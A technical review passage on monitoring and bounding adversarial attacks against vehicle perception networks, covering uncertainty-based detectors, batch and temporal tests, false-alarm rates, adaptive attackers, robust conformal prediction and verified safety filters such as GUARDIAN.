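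A monitor that treats low confidence as the sign of an attack can be misled even when it uses the raw proposals. Görnhardt and colleagues tried a simple monitor of this kind, and it performed worse as hiding attacks got stronger. They attribute this to the network becoming more confident that the hidden objects are background. Raising the alarm on high confidence instead would help against hiding attacks but ruin the monitor's performance against other attacks.

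### Uncertainty maps in segmentation

Much of the early work on uncertainty as an attack alarm concerned image classifiers. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, extended it to segmentation. For each pixel, a segmentation network outputs a probability *p_k* for each of *K* classes, and the entropy

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

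is 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if the classes share it equally. (This is the scaled version from their later work.) In one of their examples, an attack removed the pedestrians from the output, and entropy rose in the areas where it had done so.

The monitor averages the entropy, two similar measures and the probability of each class over the whole image, and passes these averages to a small classifier that labels the image clean or attacked. The monitor needs only one frame and one run of the network. One version of the classifier learns only from clean images, and another also learns from one mild attack.

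Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, repeated the test on street scenes with five networks and a much wider range of attacks. Averaged over the attacks and networks, the monitor labelled 89.36% of images correctly. This figure assumes the best threshold for each test, which nobody would know in advance.

The monitor did badly against a strong, repeated version of a basic attack, even though that attack caused a great deal of damage. The attacked network assigned large areas of the image to a few classes, often with low uncertainty, so the monitor had little to detect. The monitor also performed less well on transformer-based networks, which were harder to attack and whose output changed less.

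Maag and colleagues measured AUROCs between 80% and 100% on one convolutional network when detecting attacks that delete one class from the scene, such as all pedestrians, even though these attacks leave most pixels alone. When Görnhardt and colleagues used entropy to detect an attack that deletes cars from the output of a transformer, the AUROC was only 45%, slightly below chance. Their own method reached 76%, but with the threshold set so that 5% of clean images caused an alarm, it caught only 32% of these attacks. The two studies used different networks and attack strengths, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but an engineer can't assume that the more favourable one will carry over to another network.

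### Coded outputs for object detection

An ordinary detector has one output for each class. The method of Görnhardt and colleagues gives each class a codeword instead, a string of 0s and 1s that differs from every other codeword in exactly half of its positions, and the network predicts each digit separately. With four classes, the codewords could be:

| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Car | 1111 |
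| Pedestrian | 1010 |
| Cyclist | 1100 |
| Background | 1001 |

If the network outputs 1010, the string exactly matches the code for a pedestrian. If it outputs 1110, the string matches no class but is one digit away from car, pedestrian and cyclist, so the decoder gives each of them a probability of one third. The decoder also computes how far the digits are from any consistent answer, which here gives an error of 1.

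Real outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, but the principle is the same. Unclear objects in clean images also produce contradictory outputs, so the monitor uses the class probabilities to predict how large the contradiction would normally be. It raises an alarm if the actual contradiction differs from this prediction by an unusual amount. It learns how large a difference is normal from clean images alone, and it needs only one frame, one run of the detector and almost no extra computation.

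Görnhardt and colleagues tested the method with the detector Faster R-CNN on a collection of everyday photographs, at seven attack strengths. They compared it with a method that runs the detector three times, on the original image and on simplified versions of it, and looks for disagreement. These are the AUROCs in per cent:

| Change to the image | Coded outputs, one run | Disagreement, three runs |
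|---|---|---|
| Attack causing errors of any kind | 93.9 | 81.0 |
| Attack inventing objects | 94.7 | 82.1 |
| Attack changing labels | 93.8 | 80.9 |
| Attack hiding objects | 70.6 | 83.5 |
| Random noise, no attack | 50.2 | 34.6 |

The coded outputs did very well against invented objects, which a monitor that flags low scores would tend to miss. They did poorly against hiding attacks, and the AUROC of 70.6% understates the problem. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean images caused an alarm, the monitor caught 1.7% of the hiding attacks, so a clean image was about three times as likely to set off the alarm as an image in which objects had been hidden. The detection rate began to rise only at a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

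The monitor barely responded to random noise either. Weak noise does no harm, so no alarm is needed, but stronger noise reduced the detector's accuracy and the monitor still rarely flagged it.

On driving images the method's overall AUROC was 65.0%, compared with 74.4% on the everyday photographs. The simple confidence monitor scored 60.5% on the same driving images, so the coded outputs had only a small advantage. The tests also didn't include an attack aimed only at moving the box. The code covers only the object's class, while an ordinary output supplies the coordinates, so a box that moves 2 m but keeps the right class might not produce a contradiction.

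### Tests on a batch of images

A single image may give only weak evidence of an attack, and pooling several images can strengthen it. Zhou and colleagues compare a batch of new images with a reference set of clean ones, using the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its final decision. They measure how widely the features spread across the batch and how much random noise changes each image's features.

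To decide whether a difference is large enough for an alarm, the software mixes the new and reference images, splits them at random many times and measures the difference for each split. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than about 95% of the random ones. If the new images come from the same source as the reference images, this test keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or below, whatever network is in use.

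When all ten small photographs in a batch were attacked, the test detected essentially every batch. An earlier method of the same type detected 29%. But Zhou and colleagues tested image classifiers, not object detectors.

The test is less reliable when only a few images in a batch are attacked, as would happen in a car when an attack begins. In batches of 50 images, it caught 90% of batches when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were. At 20 frames per second, a 50-frame window covers 2.5 seconds. If frames from a car's camera behaved like these photographs, the test would probably miss an attack half a second after it began, when 20% of the window would be attacked. It would probably detect the attack after a full second, when 40% would be, but the lane-centering attack took a car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds on average.

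Larger batches improve detection but can still miss most attacks when few images are attacked. Against a stronger attack on 10% of images, the detection rate rose from 65% with batches of 50 to 96% with batches of 1,000, which would be 50 seconds of driving. With 2% of images attacked, the detection rate was only 11% even with batches of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues show that halving the attacked share requires roughly four times as much data for the same reliability. Both the batch and the reference set have to grow, because a small reference set limits how much a large batch can improve detection.

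They also tried the method on video. They took 40 frames from each of 65 attacked clips of people applying make-up or shooting arrows, and compared them with clean frames of the same activity. The test caught 81.5% of the attacked clips, with no false alarms. But 40 frames span two seconds of driving, and a car on an unfamiliar road has no clean recording of the same scene to compare them with.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the clean frames and the reference set come from the same source, and forty consecutive frames of one tunnel don't resemble a random sample of all roads. Zhou and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they replaced the clean photographs with a newer collection of the same kinds of object. False alarms rose from the intended 5% to 7.8% for one of their two measures and 9.8% for the other. With a threshold that kept false alarms on the new collection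 to 1%, both measures still caught over 99% of attacked batches, but choosing that threshold requires examples of the harmless change.

### Comparing frames over time

Cameras on a car offer another kind of evidence, because a vehicle that was ahead half a second ago should usually still be there. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, uses this to look for patches that suppress all or most detections in a scene. The method compares the current output of the detector YOLOv5 with its output half a second earlier and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It compares all 25,200 of the detector's proposals, not only the boxes retained for the planner. The average difference was 25.5 in clean driving video, with a standard deviation of 6.2, and 46.9 when a patch was present in only one of the two frames.

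Mu took 100 driving videos and made an attacked copy of each. The method caught 95% of frames with a large patch and 52% of those with a small one. For large patches, 83% of alarms were correct, but about half of the test frames contained a patch. These figures and the reported accuracy of 88% imply that roughly 19% of clean frames caused an alarm, which is almost four false alarms per second of clean video at 20 frames per second.

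Mu can tolerate so many false alarms because an alarm starts a search for the patch rather than making the car brake. The software paints over any suspicious area and runs the detector again. This defence raised the detector's accuracy on attacked video from 0.22 to 0.36 and lowered it slightly on clean video, from 0.46 to 0.44.

Defences that locate adversarial patches more accurately do not always undo their effect better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences and found that the one that best restored the detection of people was only average at locating patches.

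Checks over time can also miss some attacks. They reveal changes, so they work best when a correctly detected object suddenly vanishes. If an attack hides a stop sign from the moment it comes into view, the detector never reports the sign, so nothing vanishes. A lane position that drifts slowly to one side may differ very little from its value half a second earlier. Mu's method also assumes that the first half second of video is clean.

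### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

At 20 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every five seconds on average, and the 5% rate that researchers often use means one every second.

How many alarms are real also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one frame in 100,000 is attacked, and a monitor catches 99% of attacked frames with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of 10 million frames, 100 are attacked and 99 of those cause an alarm. The other 9,999,900 frames cause about 99,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

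$$\frac{99}{99 + 99{,}999} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%. Better detection can't fix this, since catching every attacked frame would add only one more real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a thousand times lower. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their own field. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 1,000 images produce about 50 false alarms, while only one image may be attacked.

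The usual remedy for false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur at about one frame in a million, or once every 14 hours of driving. At a 99% detection rate, an attack lasting a second would still almost certainly cause three alarms in a row. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.1 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 2 m.

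Suppose one frame in 100,000 is attacked, and the attacked frames come in one-second bursts of 20. There would then be one burst in about 28 hours of driving. Over that time, the single-frame rule would produce about 20,000 false alarms. The three-frame rule would produce about two, so about one in three of its alarms would be real.

False alarms are rarely independent, though, because low sun or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession. Suppose 1% of clean frames still cause an alarm, but after one false alarm there is a 90% chance that the next frame causes another. False alarms then come in runs that start about every 50 seconds, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. The three-frame rule therefore produces a false alarm about once a minute, which is hardly better than reacting to the first frame.

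Waiting for several alarms in a row also loses more detections when the monitor is less sensitive. If the monitor catches 30% of attacked frames, and its misses are independent, a one-second attack is almost certain to cause at least one alarm but has only about a 31% chance of causing three in a row. A rule that requires seven in a row, like the delay in the published openpilot remedy, would almost never respond to such an attack. The number of frames to wait for therefore depends on how false alarms and misses cluster in real driving, which a test on unrelated photographs can't measure.

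### Attackers who know the monitor

Most of these results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor. An adaptive attacker knows the monitor and takes it into account. Maag and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the segmentation network but that the monitor stays secret. The second assumption could easily fail for a product that anyone can buy and take apart.

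Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) explain in *AEGIS* that early detection methods relied on attacks making a network less confident, but adaptive attacks can keep its confidence high while it gives the wrong answer. Their method checks whether an image classifier's answer survives harmless changes, such as flipping the image or altering its brightness, and adds an evidential uncertainty estimate. It reached 90.7% accuracy on small photographs. But its first stage learns to recognise the same five types of attack that the test contains, so the figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attack designed to avoid it.

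Zhou and colleagues did run adaptive attacks, aimed at each of their two measures and at the combination. These are the shares of fully attacked batches that the tests caught:

| Measure | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 19% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 49% | 39% | 91% |
| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 100% |

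The spread of features was the better signal against an ordinary attack but the worse one against an attacker who knew about it, so ranking monitors by their results on ordinary attacks can be misleading. Combining the signals worked much better against such an attacker, presumably because the attacker has to satisfy more conditions while still fooling the classifier. This is the most encouraging result against adaptive attackers here, though it applies only to image classifiers and to batches in which every image is attacked. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attackers could substantially bypass existing patch defences on object detectors. Defences that used complex or random processing, or looked for properties common to all patches, were relatively robust.

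Some attackers may try to trigger false alarms. An attack can badly distort a network's confidence without changing the predicted labels, so a monitor may raise an alarm when the list of objects is still correct. The immediate harm depends on the fallback. If every alarm makes the car brake, as in the openpilot remedy, an attacker can stop the car just by causing false alarms. Over time, drivers learn to ignore repeated false alarms, or engineers raise the threshold until they stop, and real attacks then go unnoticed as well.

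An attacker can cause a missed alarm by keeping uncertainty low when the output is wrong, or a false alarm by raising uncertainty when the output is right. Making the monitor more sensitive helps prevent missed alarms but makes false alarms easier to trigger.

### What adversarial training can and can't do

The main reply to the adaptive attacker is to train the network on attacks. In adversarial training, the developer looks for the most harmful permitted change to each training image and then adjusts the network to do better on the changed image:

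$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(w,\, x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here *w* stands for the network's weights, *x* for the image, *y* for the correct answer and *L* for the loss. The change δ must stay within the set Δ, which expresses the attack strength. Developers usually train a network this way to make its answers more robust, but the training should also affect its uncertainty estimates. With the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the large errors on attacked images push the network to predict a larger σ for them, which training on clean images alone does not do. Cross-entropy similarly pulls the confidence score towards the share of correct answers under attack.

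How much this helps depends on whether the network can tell attacked images from clean ones. Suppose position errors are typically 0.3 m on clean images and 2 m on attacked ones, and a tenth of the training images are attacked. A network that can tell them apart learns to output σ = 0.3 m and σ = 2 m. One that can't learns a compromise for both:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.3^2 + 0.1 \times 2^2} = 0.69\text{ m}$$

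The estimate is more than twice as large as it should be on clean images and about a third of what it should be under attack, although its average over all training images is right.

The training also concentrates on the attacks that increase the loss most. A 2 m error with σ = 0.3 m gives a loss of 21, while an attack that leaves the position error at 0.1 m but inflates σ to 4 m gives a loss of only 1.4. The network may therefore learn to avoid large errors with a small σ but remain vulnerable to attacks that cause false alarms. A developer who cares about false alarms would have to include attacks on the uncertainty estimate in the training.

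Protection may not extend to other kinds of attack either. Maag and colleagues note that defences for segmentation networks often work against only one type. For one of the five networks, versions of their own monitor trained only on clean images outperformed those also trained on a mild attack, apparently because that attack had little in common with the others. Training on more varied attacks seems to help. Zheng and colleagues retrained existing patch defences on a large collection with 94 types of patch, which improved detection accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points, but these defences were separate from a detector's own uncertainty estimates.

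Adversarial training is also slow, because the developer has to search for an attack at every step, and it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean images. It gives no guarantee, since the search may miss the worst permitted change. Certified calibration instead seeks a bound that holds for every change within a limit.

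## What it takes to measure the effect of an attack

To set how hard a vehicle brakes or steers, a planner needs a measure of how many metres an attack has added to the error. Published figures for the "size" of an attack often measure something other than this added error.

### Three meanings of attack size

Size can mean the change to the input, the error in the perception output or the deviation of the vehicle. In the openpilot experiments, these were the share of the patch that the attacker could change, the shift in the detected lane lines and the car's distance from the lane centre. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write out the steps that connect them:

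$$o_t = g(s_t, e_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = h(o_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(\hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$$

At time *t* the vehicle has a true state *s*, such as its position and speed. The camera produces an image *o* that depends on *s* and on conditions *e*, such as the weather. The network *h* turns the image into an estimated state *ŝ*, the controller π turns the estimate into a command *u*, and the vehicle's dynamics *f* determine the next state.

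When an attack adds a change δ to the image *o*, the network's estimate becomes *h*(*o* + δ). Calculating the output error from δ therefore requires the network, and calculating the deviation also requires the controller and the dynamics. These steps then repeat from the new position, which is how small errors accumulated in the lane-centering attack.

The same change to the input can cause very different output errors. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) gives an example in which an estimator works out a position between about −1 and 1 from a single measurement. By the paper's formula, a disturbance of 0.1 in the measurement can shift the estimate by about 0.4 near one end of this range but only by about 0.02 near the other. In another experiment, a small network located a vehicle from its distances to four landmarks. With the same limit on the change to each distance, attacks caused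 larger errors when the landmarks formed a triangle than when they formed a square. Most of the landmarks in the triangle lay along one diagonal, so they gave little information about movement across it.

Output error is also a poor guide to how far the vehicle deviates. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, compared four lane detectors in much the same way as in their 2021 study, using 100 one-second simulated drives. The table gives the averages under attack:

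| Lane detector | Lane points placed correctly | Largest deviation of the car |
|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 0.72 m |

UltraFast and PolyLaneNet were almost equally accurate, but the car strayed about 50% farther with UltraFast. Among drives with the same detector, the correlation between accuracy and deviation ranged from −0.27 to 0.08, so accuracy accounted for at most about 7% of the variation in deviation.

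On clean roads the correlation was stronger, between −0.57 and −0.65. Sato and Chen interpret the minus sign as evidence that accuracy is misleading. But if they used the raw deviation figures, where larger is worse, a negative correlation means that the car strayed less when the detector was more accurate. Accuracy would then have been a reasonable guide in normal driving but not under attack.

Including the controller in the calculation makes the correlation much stronger. Sato and Chen took the lane lines from a single frame, simulated openpilot's steering response, and then let the simulated car follow the true lane for the next few frames. Under attack, the resulting deviation correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 with the deviation in the full drive. Part of this agreement comes from the method itself, because the calculation starts from a position that earlier attacked frames have already pushed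 off centre. The calculation also uses the true lane centre, which a researcher can get from a simulator or a labelled recording but a car under attack doesn't have.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap for detectors that locate objects with a pair of cameras. Attacks that slightly changed every pixel often made the detectors report ghost objects at the roadside. These false detections greatly reduced precision but hardly affected the planned path. The reverse also happens, since attackers can choose errors that matter to the vehicle. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from the detector led to collisions with the wearer in about 47% of simulated runs. Patterns designed to account for the rest of the vehicle raised this to about 82%.

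Even the vehicle's deviation needs a baseline, because a car also drifts a little without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in words, subtracts the deviation in a clean run from the deviation under attack. It counts an attack as successful if the average difference over several consecutive steps exceeds a threshold. An average over the whole run would understate attacks whose effect builds up late, and the difference at a single step could be a random fluctuation.

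### A shifted estimate with an unchanged standard deviation

An uncertainty estimate is at least in the right units for output error, but it can fail badly under attack. Suppose a lane detector's sideways errors follow a normal distribution, average zero and have a standard deviation σ of 0.25 m. An attack then shifts every estimate 0.75 m to the left, while the network continues to output σ = 0.25 m. Coverage changes as follows:

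| Interval | Coverage without the attack | Coverage under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sigma (±0.25 m) | 68% | 2.3% |
| Two sigma (±0.50 m) | 95% | 16% |

The true position lies inside the one-sigma interval only if the detector's ordinary error cancels at least 0.50 m of the shift, which is rare. Restoring 95% coverage would take an interval of about ±1.16 m, with 0.75 m for the shift and 0.41 m (1.645 × 0.25 m) for the ordinary error. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because nearly all the misses are now on one side.

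Multiplying σ by a constant, the simplest correction after training, doesn't solve the problem. Raising σ to 0.87 m would give the one-sigma interval the correct coverage of 68%, but the two-sigma interval would then be ±1.74 m and contain the true position almost every time. An engineer would also have to know the size of the shift to choose the constant, and the uncertainty estimate was supposed to reveal that shift.

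*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini et al., 2024) measured this kind of failure in conformal intervals. The network predicted the total reward that players in a simple computer game would collect. As the permitted change to the input rose from 0.01 to 0.04, coverage fell from 87.1% to 74.5%. The average interval length grew by only 2%, from 0.480 to 0.490, so someone monitoring it would have had little sign of the failure.

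### When uncertainty rises with the error

Some uncertainty estimates respond to attacks. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) tested a network that estimates depth from images. The network's error and uncertainty both rose steadily as attacks got stronger, and the uncertainty was concentrated in the parts of the image where the errors were.

Such a result shows that uncertainty is associated with error, which is useful for an alarm, but the uncertainty can still be far too small. In the lane example, suppose the attack raises σ from 0.25 m to 0.40 m, a 60% increase that would be easy to detect. The two-sigma interval, now ±0.80 m, still contains the true position in only 58% of cases instead of 95%.

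Uncertainty estimates can rank attacks perfectly by the error they cause and still understate that error. If three attacks cause errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 m and the network outputs σ values of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.30 m, the rank correlation is 1, but every σ is much too small. An engineer could record these pairs and use them to convert a σ of 0.28 m into an error of 1 m, but the conversion would work only if new attacks followed the same relation.

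There is good evidence that uncertainty scores don't reliably rise with the strength of an attack. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) traces a classifier's uncertainty on one image as an attack gets stronger. Uncertainty peaked around the strength at which the classifier began to misclassify the image, then fell, so the same score could come from a weak attack or a strong one. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), a widely used model that matches images with text was less uncertain on attacked images than on clean ones in most of 16 datasets.

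An attacker can also target the correlation between uncertainty and error. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes attacks designed to break it. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) does this without changing any of the model's predictions, using smaller changes to the image than standard attacks need. These attacks on classifiers don't prove that σ in a lane detector is equally easy to manipulate, but a conversion table based on a few known attacks offers no protection against attacks of this kind.

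### Robust conformal prediction

Another approach is to assume a maximum attack strength and calculate an interval that remains valid for every attack within it. Robust conformal prediction does this for the intervals described earlier. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, credit Gendler and colleagues with the first definition, in 2022. If *X* is a clean input with true answer *Y*, the stated set or interval *C* must satisfy

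$$P\big(Y \in C(\tilde{X})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|\tilde{X} - X\| \le \epsilon$$

where *X̃* is the input after the attack, α is the permitted miss rate and ε is the largest permitted change.

Jeary and colleagues obtain this guarantee by verification, which calculates bounds that contain a network's output for every input in a given range. The simplest methods work through the network one layer at a time, calculating the range of each layer's outputs from the range of its inputs. For example, if a unit computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 1 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1, its output is between 1 and 4. The bounds always hold but may be wider than necessary, because *a* and *b* often depend on the same pixels and can't reach their extremes together.

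Suppose a network estimates the distance to a car with an ordinary conformal margin of 1.8 m, and verification at run time shows that its estimate lies between 29.2 and 30.9 m for every image within ε of the one received. Extending this range by the margin at both ends gives an interval from 27.4 to 32.7 m. The clean image must be within ε of the received one, so its estimate is in the verified range, and the new interval contains the interval that the clean image would have produced. The new interval therefore covers the true distance at least as often as the clean image's interval would.

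The other version does the verification during calibration. For each calibration image, the engineer calculates a bound on the error that any permitted change could cause, then sets the margin using these bounds instead of the ordinary errors. This adds no computation while driving, but the engineer must recalibrate if ε changes.

In the computer game, run-time verification kept coverage between 92.8% and 98.5%. The interval length grew from 0.605 at the smallest ε to 0.855 at the largest, where the intervals were about 74% longer than the ordinary ones. This extra length follows from the assumed ε, and the intervals would be about as long if nobody had changed the input, so it is not a sign of an attack, unlike a rise in σ.

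Most other work concerns classifiers, where the method outputs a set of possible labels. Gendler and colleagues averaged the results for many copies of an image with added random noise, a technique called randomised smoothing. The average changes slowly as the image changes, so its largest possible change is easy to calculate. But they did not allow for the error from using a limited number of copies, and a later correction made the sets much larger. These are Jeary and colleagues' results for small photographs with ten possible labels and a coverage target of 90%:

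| Method | Coverage under attack | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 87.8% | 1.7 |
| Smoothing, corrected | 100% | 10.0 |
| Smoothing, corrected and then refined | 98.3% | 8.4 |
| Verification at run time | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| Verification during calibration | 99.5% | 5.0 |

The corrected smoothing method returned every label for every image, so its sets always included the correct label but gave a planner no information. Verification gave more useful sets, but it took 7.2 seconds per image on a somewhat larger network. Jeary and colleagues expect that for large networks, exact verification would take too long and approximate verification would give bounds too loose to use.

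Massena and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using networks whose outputs can't change by more than the input does. Calculating the worst case then takes hardly any extra time, even for large photographs. But a developer has to build and train the network with this limit.

Massena and colleagues also show how to bound how far an attack could lower the coverage of unenlarged sets. The bound holds for all attack strengths at once, so an engineer could use it to find the strength at which guaranteed coverage drops below, say, 80%. Earlier guarantees of this type contained a subtle mistake related to overfitting, which they fix by using a separate set of evaluation images.

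Other researchers have weakened the guarantee to make it easier to achieve. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) covers most changes drawn from a chosen distribution, which suits sensor noise better than an attacker who looks for the worst change. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy of each image, but its guarantee is an average over the noise as well as the images, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

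*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, November 2026) applied a similar idea to certificates that an attack can't change a classifier's label. Smoothing certified 70% of the images in a large photograph collection but took 2,000 runs of the network per image, or 40,000 runs per second for a camera at 20 frames per second. The paper's substitute needed 51 runs per image, only one of them for the certificate, and certified 56%. Up to 5% of images may receive a certificate even though an attack has changed their label. Like ordinary conformal coverage, that limit holds only on average.

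None of these experiments tests the position of a box or a lane line. The method can in principle be applied to positions, as the computer game shows, but a lane detector is much larger than the networks that Jeary and colleagues verified for that purpose.

### Certified calibration

Confidence scores can have worst-case guarantees too. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) first show why such guarantees are needed. They raised an image classifier's calibration error from 3.70% to 47.23% by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. None of the predicted labels changed, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the attack. A classifier with adversarial training was more resistant, but another attack still raised its calibration error from 9.03% to 13.54%.

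Their guarantee starts from randomised smoothing, which gives each prediction an attack strength below which its label can't change, and a lower and an upper limit for its score. Suppose ten predictions have a score of 0.9 and nine are correct, so the calibration error is 0. If an attack within the limit can move each score anywhere between 0.70 and 0.97, the worst case is a score of 0.70 for the nine correct predictions and 0.97 for the wrong one. The calibration error is then

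$$0.9 \times |1 - 0.70| + 0.1 \times |0 - 0.97| = 0.367$$

With real data, finding the worst case is harder because a small change can move a score into a different bin. Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically, so their certified calibration error is approximate, and a worse combination may exist. They can calculate an exact bound for the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). In the example, the Brier score rises from 0.09 to at most 0.175.

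This would help an engineer who uses scores to decide whether an object is there, although Emde and colleagues tested only classifiers. It gives no bound in metres.

### GUARDIAN: verification while the vehicle moves

Rober and colleagues carry a bound on the input all the way to the vehicle's motion. Their method, GUARDIAN, repeats four steps while the vehicle moves. For an aircraft taxiing along a runway 20 m wide, with invented numbers for the first three, they are:

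1. **Input limit.** The engineer assumes that an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The clean image must then be within ε of the received one at every pixel.
2. **Verified output bounds.** A verification program calculates the lowest and highest estimate that the network could output for any such image. The network may place the aircraft 6.0 m left of the centreline, with verified bounds of 5.1 and 7.4 m.
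3. **Added estimation error.** The network isn't perfect on clean images either. If its error there is never more than 0.6 m, the aircraft is between 4.5 and 8.0 m left of the centreline.
4. **Safety filter.** The filter checks whether the intended steering command is safe for every position and heading within the bounds. If it is, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the command that is best in the worst case.

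The filter relies on a calculation done in advance. For every combination of position and heading, the developer works out whether some sequence of commands can keep the aircraft on the runway whatever disturbances occur within set limits. The result is a function *V*, which is zero or more for states from which the aircraft can stay safe and negative for the others. At each step the filter calculates

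$$\Phi(u) = \min_{s,\,d}\; V\big(f(s, u, d)\big)$$

where *u* is the steering command, *s* ranges over all states within the bounds, and *d* over all permitted disturbances. A command passes if Φ(*u*) is at least 0.

Rober and colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. The aircraft moved at 5 m/s, and a small network estimated its position and heading from images of 8 × 16 pixels. An attack with ε = 0.021 made the unprotected aircraft leave the runway, but it stayed on the runway with GUARDIAN. Each step took about 0.032 seconds to compute, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands. They also simulated 100,000 other paths that were consistent with what the network had received, and none left the runway.

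At one point in the test, the bounds on the aircraft's position extended past the runway's edge, so the aircraft might already have left the runway. The filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn, which was the safe direction for every position within the bounds. The method can therefore keep a vehicle safe when its exact position is unknown, provided that one command is safe for all the possible positions.

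The proof makes two assumptions. First, near the edge of the safe region, some steering direction must be safe for all nearby states, which the developer can check in advance. Second, the attack strength and the estimation error must be small enough that every state the vehicle might be in needs the same response, which the software has to check as the vehicle moves. The guarantee no longer applies if, for example, an aircraft could be near either edge of the runway, because turning right might keep it on the runway or take it off.

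The estimation error on clean images must also stay within its bound. Engineers measure this bound after training, but it might not hold in fog or at an unfamiliar airport. Peper and colleagues address this problem for similar guarantees by calculating the probability that data from a new environment fit the assumed model of perception errors. The safety guarantee then has two parts, such as a 95% chance that the model fits and, if it does, at least a 99% chance of a safe run. The method requires test drives in the new environment and doesn't show whether an attacker is present.

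The limit on pixel changes is the most restrictive assumption for a road vehicle. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.021 is about 5 levels out of 255. A printed patch or a dirty-looking road changes some pixels far more than that. Raising ε to cover such changes at every pixel would make the bounds so wide that hardly any command would pass. A limit on the patch's area would describe the threat better, but the verification would then have to consider every possible patch position.

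Scaling to larger images and more state variables is difficult. The test images have 128 pixels, while a Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million, and verification takes longer as the network grows. Calculating *V* in advance usually requires dividing each state variable into a grid. With 100 values per variable, three variables give a million combinations and six give a trillion. Rober and colleagues suggest learned approximations of *V* as future work. The proof also covers only one control input at a time, although they handle a vehicle that moves in two directions by treating each direction separately.

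GUARDIAN bounds the worst case for an assumed attack strength, ε, but does not estimate how strong the actual attack was. For a given received image, the bounds are the same whether the attacker used all of ε, a quarter of it or none. If the attacker exceeded ε, the software would still calculate bounds, but the true state might lie outside them. A planner can use the bounds to choose a safe command, but an investigator can't use them to work out how far an attack moved the estimate.

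### A second sensor or a corrected output

Estimating an attack's effect requires information that the attack hasn't affected. Suppose an attack shifts a camera's position estimate by 0.75 m, and an unaffected sensor measures the same position. If both have a standard deviation of 0.25 m, the difference between them averages 0.75 m, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 m. For a single frame with a difference of 0.75 m, the 95% confidence interval for the shift would be 0.06 to 1.44 m. With the same average difference over ten frames, the interval would narrow to 0.53 to 0.97 m, if the frames' errors are independent. This estimate needs no assumption about ε and works as well for a patch as for small pixel changes.

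*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses such a comparison to detect attacks on localisation, the component that works out a car's position from several sensors. The defence checks this position against the lane lines that a camera detects. It adds up the differences over time, so a small but persistent disagreement eventually triggers an alarm. The car then tries to stop inside its lane.

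The study evaluates the defence by how far the car deviates sideways, in metres. It reports the deviation before the alarm, which should be less than the distance at which the car touches the lane line. It also reports the largest deviation before the car stops and the deviation once it has stopped. Unlike a detection rate alone, these figures show whether an alarm came early enough to be useful.

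A difference between two sensors' readings doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The localisation defence relies on the lane detector, but the dirty-road attack targets that component. An attack on both sensors could shift their readings by the same amount and leave no difference. A third sensor can help identify the faulty one if it doesn't share the weakness.

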